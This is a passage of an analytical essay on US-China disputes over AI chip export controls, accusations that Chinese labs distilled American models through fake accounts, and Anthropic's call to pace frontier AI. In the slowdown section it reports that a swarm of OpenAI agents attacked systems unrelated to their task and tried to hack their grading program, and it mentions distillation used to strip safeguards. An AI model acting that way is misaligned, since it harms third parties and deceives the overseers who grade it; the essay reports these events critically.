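A month later, Chinese officials extended the argument to AI models, after American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for distillation. The Commerce Ministry accused the American officials of "AI hegemonism" in its *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. It said that some Chinese models had already taken the lead in certain capabilities and that Washington was threatening to suppress the companies behind them. The ministry was accusing the United States of punishing China for what its companies had made, whereas the complaint in the chip dispute was that the United States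 was withholding something China wanted to buy.

### What the legal claim needs

"Market rules" is too vague to test, but "multilateral trade rules" points to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members generally may not restrict exports by quota or licence. But they may take action they consider necessary for their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when goods are traded to supply a military or during an emergency in international relations. The Chinese claim holds only if the chip controls fall outside that exception.

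Washington has long maintained that each country judges its own security needs. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel disagreed, holding that panels can review whether the circumstances that would justify a security claim exist. China could therefore make a serious case, and in December 2022 it opened one against the first chip controls. But calling the violation "blatant" assumes what a panel would have to decide.

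The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction depends on how strong a link a country needs before it may regulate what happens abroad. Washington usually relies on the origin of the technology. That link is fairly strong for an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre, because an American company designed the chip and the buyer knew it came with conditions. For a Huawei chip in Shenzhen, the link may be no more than American software or machinery used somewhere in its production. China's legal objection is therefore much stronger against the May 2025 guidance than against the remote-access rule.

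### What the moral claim needs

Chinese officials often invoke the right to development, which the United Nations General Assembly declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against. The declaration is not binding, and it does not mention a right to buy particular products.

The argument that Nvidia should be free to sell its best chips to Chinese companies because AI is a shared asset of humanity depends on two further claims. The first is that people need the best chips to share in AI's benefits, and can't do so by using finished models, for example. The second is that the danger of misuse doesn't outweigh those benefits. Someone who regards vaccines as a common good can still want strict controls on the viruses that laboratories use to develop them.

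The Diffusion Rule was the best evidence for Beijing's moral claim that American policy was holding back developing countries as a group, because the allies it exempted from caps were all rich. But the rule also imposed caps on Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich too, so closeness to Washington mattered more than wealth. Beijing's case weakened once the Trump administration dropped the rule.

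Some Chinese commentators undercut the containment claim by playing down the controls' effect. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Global Times in January 2025 that Chinese operators and some computing centres already relied almost entirely on domestic chips. If so, the controls were depriving China of very little. Chen Hong argued more carefully in November 2026 that the United States can raise China's costs but can't cap its growth.

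### Western critics who agree with part of it

American companies have attacked the controls in language that Chinese officials readily borrowed. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. Chinese officials likewise complain that the controls cover ordinary commercial goods. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, called the rule extreme overreach. Even the Trump administration, when it dropped the rule, made a complaint about second-tier treatment similar to Guo's.

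These critics have different aims from Beijing's, however, and they also have sales at stake. Glueck feared that the rule would hand most of the global AI chip market to Chinese competitors, and Nvidia feared that it would weaken America's global competitiveness. They object that the controls will make America lose the dominance that Beijing says the controls exist to preserve.

In Europe, the shared complaint is about jurisdiction. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment. If talks failed, Washington would impose its own restrictions on foreign suppliers, covering repairs and software updates as well as new machines. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking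 Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced of these machines, expects about a fifth of its sales this year to come from China. But the Netherlands already requires export licences for some of the machines. It accepts that they can be a security matter, but objects to Washington deciding for it.

### From effect to motive

These critics don't have to show why Washington acts as it does, but China does, because it concludes that the controls are meant to contain it. Its premises don't establish that purpose. A control can serve security and still hold back an economy, because the same chips have both military and commercial uses.

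Suppose an observer starts out undecided between a security motive and a dominance motive. Harm to Chinese companies is very likely in either case, say 90 per cent if Washington cares about security and 95 per cent if it cares about dominance. On learning that the harm has occurred, the observer should put the probability of dominance at

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The figures are invented, but similar figures give much the same result. An observer can learn almost nothing from the harm. The same is true of rules that reach into other countries, since a security control would be useless if the Chinese military could avoid it by renting chips in Malaysia.

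CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This is some evidence for China's argument that the controls are containment, because a chip that can help design a weapon today will be just as able to do so in three years. Its age matters only if the aim is to stay ahead. But staying ahead can itself be a security aim, since armies also compete.

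The exemptions in the remote-access rule can be cited both for and against the containment argument. Chen argued that exempting American companies from licences in the five named countries showed a commercial motive. An American official could answer that these companies are easier to supervise. The exemption for recommendation systems is harder to reconcile with containment. Online shops and social media are among China's biggest technology businesses, and a government trying to damage the Chinese economy would have been unlikely to exempt the software that helps them sell.

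The chips also don't always go to ordinary commercial uses once they reach China. On 12 November 2026 a journalist asked Mao about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does a good deal of defence research, had obtained several H200s despite the controls. Mao said she was not aware of the specific situation and repeated that China opposed the unjustified suppression of its institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

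The charge that Washington wants "dominance, not safety" is a false choice if Washington wants the lead in AI for safety's sake. Beijing could make a better argument by dropping the accusation of bad faith. Any harm that a ban on exporting missile parts does to the buyer's civilian industry is a by-product, whereas controls on frontier compute would make America safer by slowing AI development in China. A Chinese official could therefore accept that Washington is sincerely afraid and still call the controls containment. Washington would then have to show that the danger is great enough to justify holding back another country's AI industry, and that the controls reduce that danger.

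## China's charge of double standards over distillation

American labs accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a huge scale by training on the models' answers without permission. In 2026 the US government took up the complaint and threatened sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry replied that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that the US government objects only when Chinese companies do it.

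### The American accusation

OpenAI went to Congress first. In a memo of 12 February 2026 to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). It cited signs that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts. Whenever Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers.

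Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Some requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is useful for teaching a student model a method. Requests from DeepSeek's accounts also included some for censorship-safe ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, which few ordinary customers would want. But apart from an approximation of one prompt, Anthropic's post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders must largely trust the attribution.

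The White House joined in on 23 April. In a memorandum, NSTM-4, White House science director Michael Kratsios told federal departments that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. Their makers can still offer similar scores on selected benchmarks at a lower price, and distillers can use such campaigns to remove security protocols, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

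NSTM-4 committed the government to share information with American labs, help them coordinate, develop defences with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It named no company and imposed no penalty. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of "attackers" and allow, but not require, the president to freeze their property, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

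The threats became specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The open-weight model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks, according to PC Watch, a Japanese technology site. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on television on 21 July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American technology.

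Kratsios wrote the same day that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to the German broadcaster DW (2026), he said the company had built an internal system for switching between access routes to avoid detection and had probably trained models on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and attributed it to original improvements in the model's architecture. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the officials, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models came from distilling OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

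The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the most detailed accusation on 8 September. Their joint advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also alleged that distillation was "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in Caixin Global, 2026).

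SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists allegations that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts, and that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from direction. The agencies also seem to have relied partly on the labs. They reported that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but Anthropic had already published this in its February post, so the advisory doesn't independently confirm it.

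DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, a figure that alarmed American investors in early 2025. The agencies called it misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek itself had said the figure covered only the final training. But most of the models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after the first version of V3 appeared in December 2024, so distilling them could have helped only later versions.

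### A common technique, which Americans also use

China first responded on 24 April, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the White House had no evidence and should abandon its bias, according to *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Ministry argued China's case more fully in two statements, on 27 July and 9 September.

Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints the full Chinese text of the September statement beside an English translation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carries a milder version, without the ministry's attacks on American labs' contract terms and on the use of security agencies. The ministry says in both statements that the accusations have no factual basis, but it also devotes much of the September statement to defending distillation. Its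 position is roughly that the companies didn't do what Washington alleges and that distillation is acceptable anyway.

The ministry calls distillation a "neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use. Anthropic also called the technique legitimate in the post that accused the three Chinese companies, and Kratsios has said it plays a vital role in open innovation. American universities used it early on. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, both trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models.

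Americans object to how the Chinese companies got the answers. According to Anthropic, the companies used false identities to reach a service that had refused to deal with them. The ministry's point about neutrality doesn't answer that objection, because whether a neutral technique such as photocopying is acceptable still depends on what someone copies and how they got it.

The ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models is true of at least one. According to Asia Times, the American company Thinking Machines Lab said when it launched its Inkling model in July 2026 that it had largely modelled the architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and had started the later stage of training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The ministry's July statement said that "many" companies did this, which would take more examples to establish. It introduced that claim with "it is understood",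 but in September the ministry cited American companies' own research reports.

Fudan University's other example is Composer 2, a model that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built by further training the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This practice is different from distillation. The company had promoted Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and a co-founder admitted the connection only after outside developers found an internal model name.

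American officials can approve of Inkling and condemn Moonshot without applying a double standard, because the two cases differ in how the developers could get access to the other company's model. K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines could run it on its own computers without lying to anyone. Claude's weights are not public, and Anthropic had refused to sell Chinese labs access to the model.

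But the American definition of the offence also depends on nationality. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines the term as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American startup that used 20,000 fake accounts to do the same would be breaking its contract and perhaps the law, but it wouldn't meet this definition. American officials can reply that a Chinese lab is harder to sue and may pass what it learns to the Chinese military. These are reasons to treat Chinese companies differently, but they have little to do with intellectual property.

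A China Daily editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), found another inconsistency. Chinese open-weight models would not have to undergo government safety tests under a voluntary framework that American officials were completing with the labs in August, which in practice left American companies free to use and distil them. The editorial took this as an admission that the models had become too important to ignore. The exemption also seems strange on safety grounds if Kimi K3 was illicitly distilled, because Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

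### Release dates and the startups' letter

In July China's Ministry of Commerce complained that American officials were ignoring how close together Chinese and American models are released. The implication is that a company can't copy a model that has only just been released. For example, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 on the same day in April that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so DeepSeek can't have copied much of V4 from GPT-5.5.

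It could still have been trained partly on answers from models released before GPT-5.5. Distillers don't have to wait for the newest model, and they can switch to it quickly when it arrives, as MiniMax allegedly did within a day. A company can also spend months training on ordinary text and then use a rival model's answers in the last few weeks to improve its own model's programming or reasoning.

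The argument from dates does limit some American claims. Moonshot released K3 fifteen days after Fable returned to the market following its June withdrawal. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch takes far longer than that. If Moonshot did distil Fable, it most likely used Fable's answers to finish a model that already existed, and most of K3's capabilities can't have come from Fable.

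The lead that the ministry claims for some Chinese models, for instance in front-end web development, is decent evidence that their developers do more than copy. But a model trained on another model's outputs can still outperform it at some tasks, because its developer can also use outputs from other models or have it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The July statement also cites nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. According to the ministry, the startups feared that a cut-off would make American companies less competitive. That is a good argument against a ban, since many of them build on these models and sanctions could put their products in legal trouble. But it has no bearing on whether Moonshot used fake accounts, because a startup could believe everything in the advisory and still want to keep a cheap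 model.

The startups were not clearly at odds with the administration either. In July it said that it supported open-weight models and wanted to punish theft, but the two aims are hard to combine in practice. If the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies that use Kimi would have to work out with their lawyers which dealings with Moonshot were still legal.

### The labs' terms and the security agencies

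In its September statement, the ministry addressed the point about consent, which it had not done in July. It argues that certain American labs abuse their competitive position by putting "unfair terms", such as broad geographic restrictions, into their user agreements, and that Washington's accusations seem designed to endorse those terms. If the terms are illegitimate, breaking them looks less like theft. The Chinese expression translated as "unfair terms" is harsher and means "overlord clauses", a common complaint about contracts that a powerful company imposes on customers who can't negotiate.

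The ministry named no lab, but the description fits Anthropic. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses majority-owned by organisations headquartered in China or another restricted region, wherever those businesses operate. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that no other frontier lab had gone so far, and presented the ban as putting national security first. A software company in Munich would lose access to Claude if a Shanghai firm bought 51 per cent of it, whatever its software does.

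The restriction is broad and affects many customers who have never distilled anything. But a private company can usually choose its customers unless it dominates a market, and the ministry didn't try to show that Anthropic does. Claude competes with several American models and with the Chinese models whose success the ministry celebrates. Beijing also has its own access controls. According to SecureWorld, the grey-market resellers that Chinese labs use, known as "transfer stations", get around these controls as well as the American ones.

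A larger gap in the argument is that the leading American labs also forbid customers, wherever they are based, to train competing models on their models' answers. A Chinese lab that distilled Claude would therefore be in breach even without any geographic restriction. The ministry would do better to attack that clause, which stops paying customers from using the answers they bought to compete with the seller.

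Its last charge is that Washington is tying the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security and using security agencies to interfere in commerce. The labs do have a commercial interest, because a competitor that acquires a skill cheaply can undercut the company that paid to develop it. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for chip export controls, which it had long supported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in NSTM-4 the government promises to help with this kind of coordination. Most competition regulators would take an interest in three of an industry's largest competitors working together with official encouragement.

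The agencies also advised labs to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers of any change. An ordinary customer whom a lab wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and, as The Next Web points out, would have no way of knowing.

Yet an advisory is not binding, and these agencies routinely warn companies about people who break into or misuse their systems. The public also has an interest at stake if distillation carries dangerous skills into models without safeguards. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. This shows that the military uses Chinese models, but not that the useful parts came from American ones.

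The best public test of K3 came in July, when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found it significantly less capable of carrying out cyberattacks than other frontier models, Axios reported. Moonshot therefore doesn't seem to have acquired from Fable the skill that worries security agencies most.

### Who owns a model's answers

Bessent and Kratsios say intellectual property was stolen, while the ministry says the accusation has no legal basis. Both sides overstate how settled the law is. Fudan University notes that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

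A lab would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote, because American courts have held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Trade secret law looks more promising. Federal law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so the fake accounts might matter more than the copying. A lab would still have to show that answers it sells to millions of customers reveal a secret. It would have its best chance with the hidden reasoning that distillers tried to extract, because labs keep that from customers.

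Breach of contract is a much simpler claim. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Chinese labs opened accounts under false pretences to obtain a service and then broke its terms. That would refute the claim that the complaint has no legal basis, but it would not prove "theft". The House bill would partly avoid this problem by defining "model extraction attacks" as a separate offence and attaching sanctions to them.

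The charge of hypocrisy is strongest when it concerns the labs' own training data. Fudan University notes that a group of authors sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it allowed the claims about pirated copies to proceed. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that September. When the company accused the Chinese labs of distillation five months later, Elon Musk mocked it, saying it was complaining about the theft of things it had stolen from human programmers.

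The Commerce Ministry didn't use this argument in either statement. One likely reason is that Chinese labs have also trained on much of other people's writing, and the ministry wouldn't want authors to demand payment from them.

The book case only partly supports Beijing's charge. The court was lenient about training on the books but strict about how Anthropic had acquired them. On the same principle, training on Claude's answers might be acceptable, but getting them through fake accounts would not be, which is close to the American position. American law also made an American company pay. The remaining double standard is the size of the response. Authors who thought Anthropic had stolen their work had to hire lawyers, while Anthropic had the support of a White House memorandum and an FBI warning.

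### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Public evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models is fairly good, but how much they gained is much less clear. In spring 2026 a Just Security article favouring sanctions conceded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The September advisory asserted that distillation was the core of all six companies' strategies, but its list of what each company extracted doesn't show how much the company learned from it.

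According to CNAS, properly measuring the effect of distilled data would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without that data. Researchers have neither the model nor the data, and a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Token counts give a rough idea of scale. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. If the average was similar for all three companies, the totals would be:

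| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of exchanges | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 79% | 122–325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 21% | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1% | 1.4–3.8 billion |

For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in the stage where a model learns to imitate good answers. Dividing the extracted tokens equally among the three companies would give each only 8 to 21 times that amount, although CNAS concludes that they exceed it "by orders of magnitude" even when divided. By Anthropic's numbers, DeepSeek actually took fewer tokens than R1's examples contained, while MiniMax took at least 19 times as many, so the case for heavy reliance is far stronger against MiniMax. Those numbers cover only what one lab detected, however, and the agencies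 say DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Even MiniMax's total is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training. It can still matter, because a model can learn more from a worked solution to a hard programming problem than from thousands of ordinary web pages.

CNAS also argues that the Chinese companies are capable and in a ruthless market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to invest so much in distillation if it didn't work. It is reasonable to infer from this that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because resellers offer access at a fraction of the official price and even a modest gain might be worth the money. CNAS also cites a Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, who said that Chinese AI companies had to break free of "their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS reads as a reference to distillation.

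In June 2026 CNAS observed that Chinese models came closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, because science and programming skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to devote scarce compute to the skills that customers pay for.

Fudan University argues that distillation can't account for the advances in how Chinese models work internally. DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts efficiently are the best example. A student model learns from its teacher's answers, which don't reveal the teacher's internal design. DeepSeek also published its designs, and Thinking Machines borrowed one of them. But a company can invent an efficient design and still take good training data from somebody else.

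Anthropic has claimed that the rapid progress of the Chinese labs it named depends "in significant part" on American models, and therefore doesn't prove that chip controls don't work. The company may be right, but it hasn't published the measurements that would show it. The House bill would require the government to investigate each distiller, and Just Security expects the resulting reports to include findings on how much distillation contributes to each lab's models.

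## China's answer to American labs that call for a slowdown

Seven months after Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole AI industry to slow down. He also asked the US government to make sure that China couldn't use the delay to catch up. The two requests together fit what Chinese critics had long suspected, that American warnings about dangerous AI were really a way to hold back Chinese rivals.

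### Why Anthropic wants a lead before a slowdown

Amodei has long argued that chips determine how close China can get to the frontier. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that whether the company kept making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips it could obtain.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) turns that view into a strategy by describing two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies use that lead to set rules for the technology. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

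Some of Anthropic's reasons concern power. In April it had given selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. Its safety argument is that when labs are closely matched, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to pass rules that might make them fall behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

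The May paper does not commit American labs to using their lead to proceed more cautiously. In the future Anthropic prefers, they keep releasing much stronger models and their lead keeps growing. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was asking China to accept second place and offering very little in return.

On 11 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed strict domestic rules under which independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Abroad, he wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression,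 which for the Chinese Communist Party would mean giving up methods it uses to govern. He wrote that the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that refused, openly stating an aim that Chinese officials usually have to infer from American policy.

By September Amodei had decided that testing wasn't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

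Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to persuade authoritarian ones, above all China, to join. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely.

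Anthropic's CEO wanted Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and distillation. He also wanted better protection for model weights. If Washington did this well, he wrote, it would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a large lead gives democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

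Some simple arithmetic shows how the lead and the slowdown are connected. Suppose American labs drop to half their normal speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. Every month the lead shrinks by half a month, so a six-month lead lasts

6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

In those 12 months the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so their models arrive six months late. A 24-month lead would last 48 months and allow a delay of 24. If the rival won't slow down, a leader can delay its models by at most the length of its lead before the rival catches up. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, which matches the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had set as its goal in May.

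Amodei also wrote that pacing needn't sacrifice America's lead. But slowing down would use up that lead unless China slowed down too. If American labs worked at half speed, the United States would have to hold China to half speed to stay equally far ahead, and to less than that to widen its lead. The plan therefore amounts to a slowdown in both countries, which American labs would choose for themselves and American export controls would impose on China.

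### Support and dissent in the American industry

OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed Amodei the same day. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk as posting "Dario is right". Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. All four endorsed pacing, but that doesn't show that they support every measure against China.

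The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of the labs, including Amodei, had already signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia would probably lose orders in a slowdown, and it would lose customers under tighter export controls. On 14 September Trump phoned Huang during a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speakerphone, and the audience heard Trump describe fears about AI as a "hoax".

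Open-weight models are another source of disagreement. Anthropic had warned in May that their safeguards can be removed, and a slowdown would be hard to enforce once the weights are public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to a BBC report that Global Times cites. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told CNBC that China was winning the race with open-weight models while American developers were "building in silos". His company distributes such models, so he has a stake in their success. An AI agent belonging to one of those American developers had also just attacked the company.

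### What Beijing said, and what it didn't

On 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo replied briefly that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua reports, Guo mentioned neither Amodei nor chip controls.

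The answer was milder than most of what Guo has said about chips. The ministry had little to gain from a quarrel, because Amodei holds no public office and Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later.

Guo didn't specify which fear he objected to spreading. Amodei had warned both that AI could escape human control and that China could take the lead. Guo probably meant the second warning, because senior Chinese officials take the first seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

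KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes what is apparently the same article. It says that a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The article came out only a day after Amodei's essay, so its author had probably finished it before then, and it's best not to treat it as a reply.

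*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) is almost certainly wrong to report that the Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". It cites the Global Times article about Amodei's commercial motives, which places the ministry's comments "just days before" the essay and presents them as an answer to the American accusations of distillation. That fits the statement of 9 September.

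### The "Cold War script"

Global Times, which can't commit the government to anything, attacked Amodei much more harshly on 13 September. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) reproduces the Chinese text under a headline meaning roughly "Taking aim at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". "Tech right" is a strange label for Amodei, who, as Global Times itself soon noted, had urged his network to support Kamala Harris and appeared to be a registered Democrat.

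Despite its headline, the text accepts that AI's rapid progress has brought safety risks, including a possible loss of control, and calls these a problem for all humanity. It objects that Amodei would "choke" China first and offer conditional talks about a joint slowdown afterwards. It lists three of his measures: the ban on chips and chip-making equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and protection against the theft of weights. It infers from these that the real aim is to contain China's AI, preserve Washington's monopoly and keep China out of global governance, and it groups the plan with Washington's Pax Silica coalition.

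The list is accurate, but protecting model weights isn't evidence of containment. Chinese companies also protect their secrets from hackers, and preventing theft doesn't deprive a country of anything it was entitled to. The charge about governance is weak too, because Amodei's plan includes trying to reach an agreement with China. A better complaint would be that American companies and their allies might settle most of the rules before China had any say.

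Global Times claims that excluding China would make the plan self-defeating. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the English wording is that exclusion would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". Global Times doesn't explain how. It may mean that Chinese labs wouldn't learn from American accidents and would have to repeat them, or that they would ignore speed limits that other countries had agreed without them.

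The first problem is fairly easy to solve, because American labs can share incident reports without selling chips. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation of the OpenAI case, so Chinese researchers could read it too. The second problem is more serious, but a lab with too few chips will also train fewer dangerous models, whether or not it has agreed to any limit. The OpenAI swarm came from a lab with plenty of compute, which suggests a chip shortage isn't the main cause of such accidents.

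Other Chinese commentators suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure". He argued that this makes the company more influential and valuable, and makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

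Some Americans have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial pressure but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares, citing a potential market of $30 trillion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of a race with China benefits the executives who promote it. One of them, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

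Anthropic would benefit from parts of its plan. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown tends to favour whoever is ahead when it begins. But a company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to ask for the government to be able to block its models. Anthropic was also calling for chip controls long before Amodei wanted a slowdown, so it didn't invent the dangers it cites for a slowdown as an excuse for the controls, though it evidently had other reasons for wanting the controls too.

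### Asking a rival for help while holding it back

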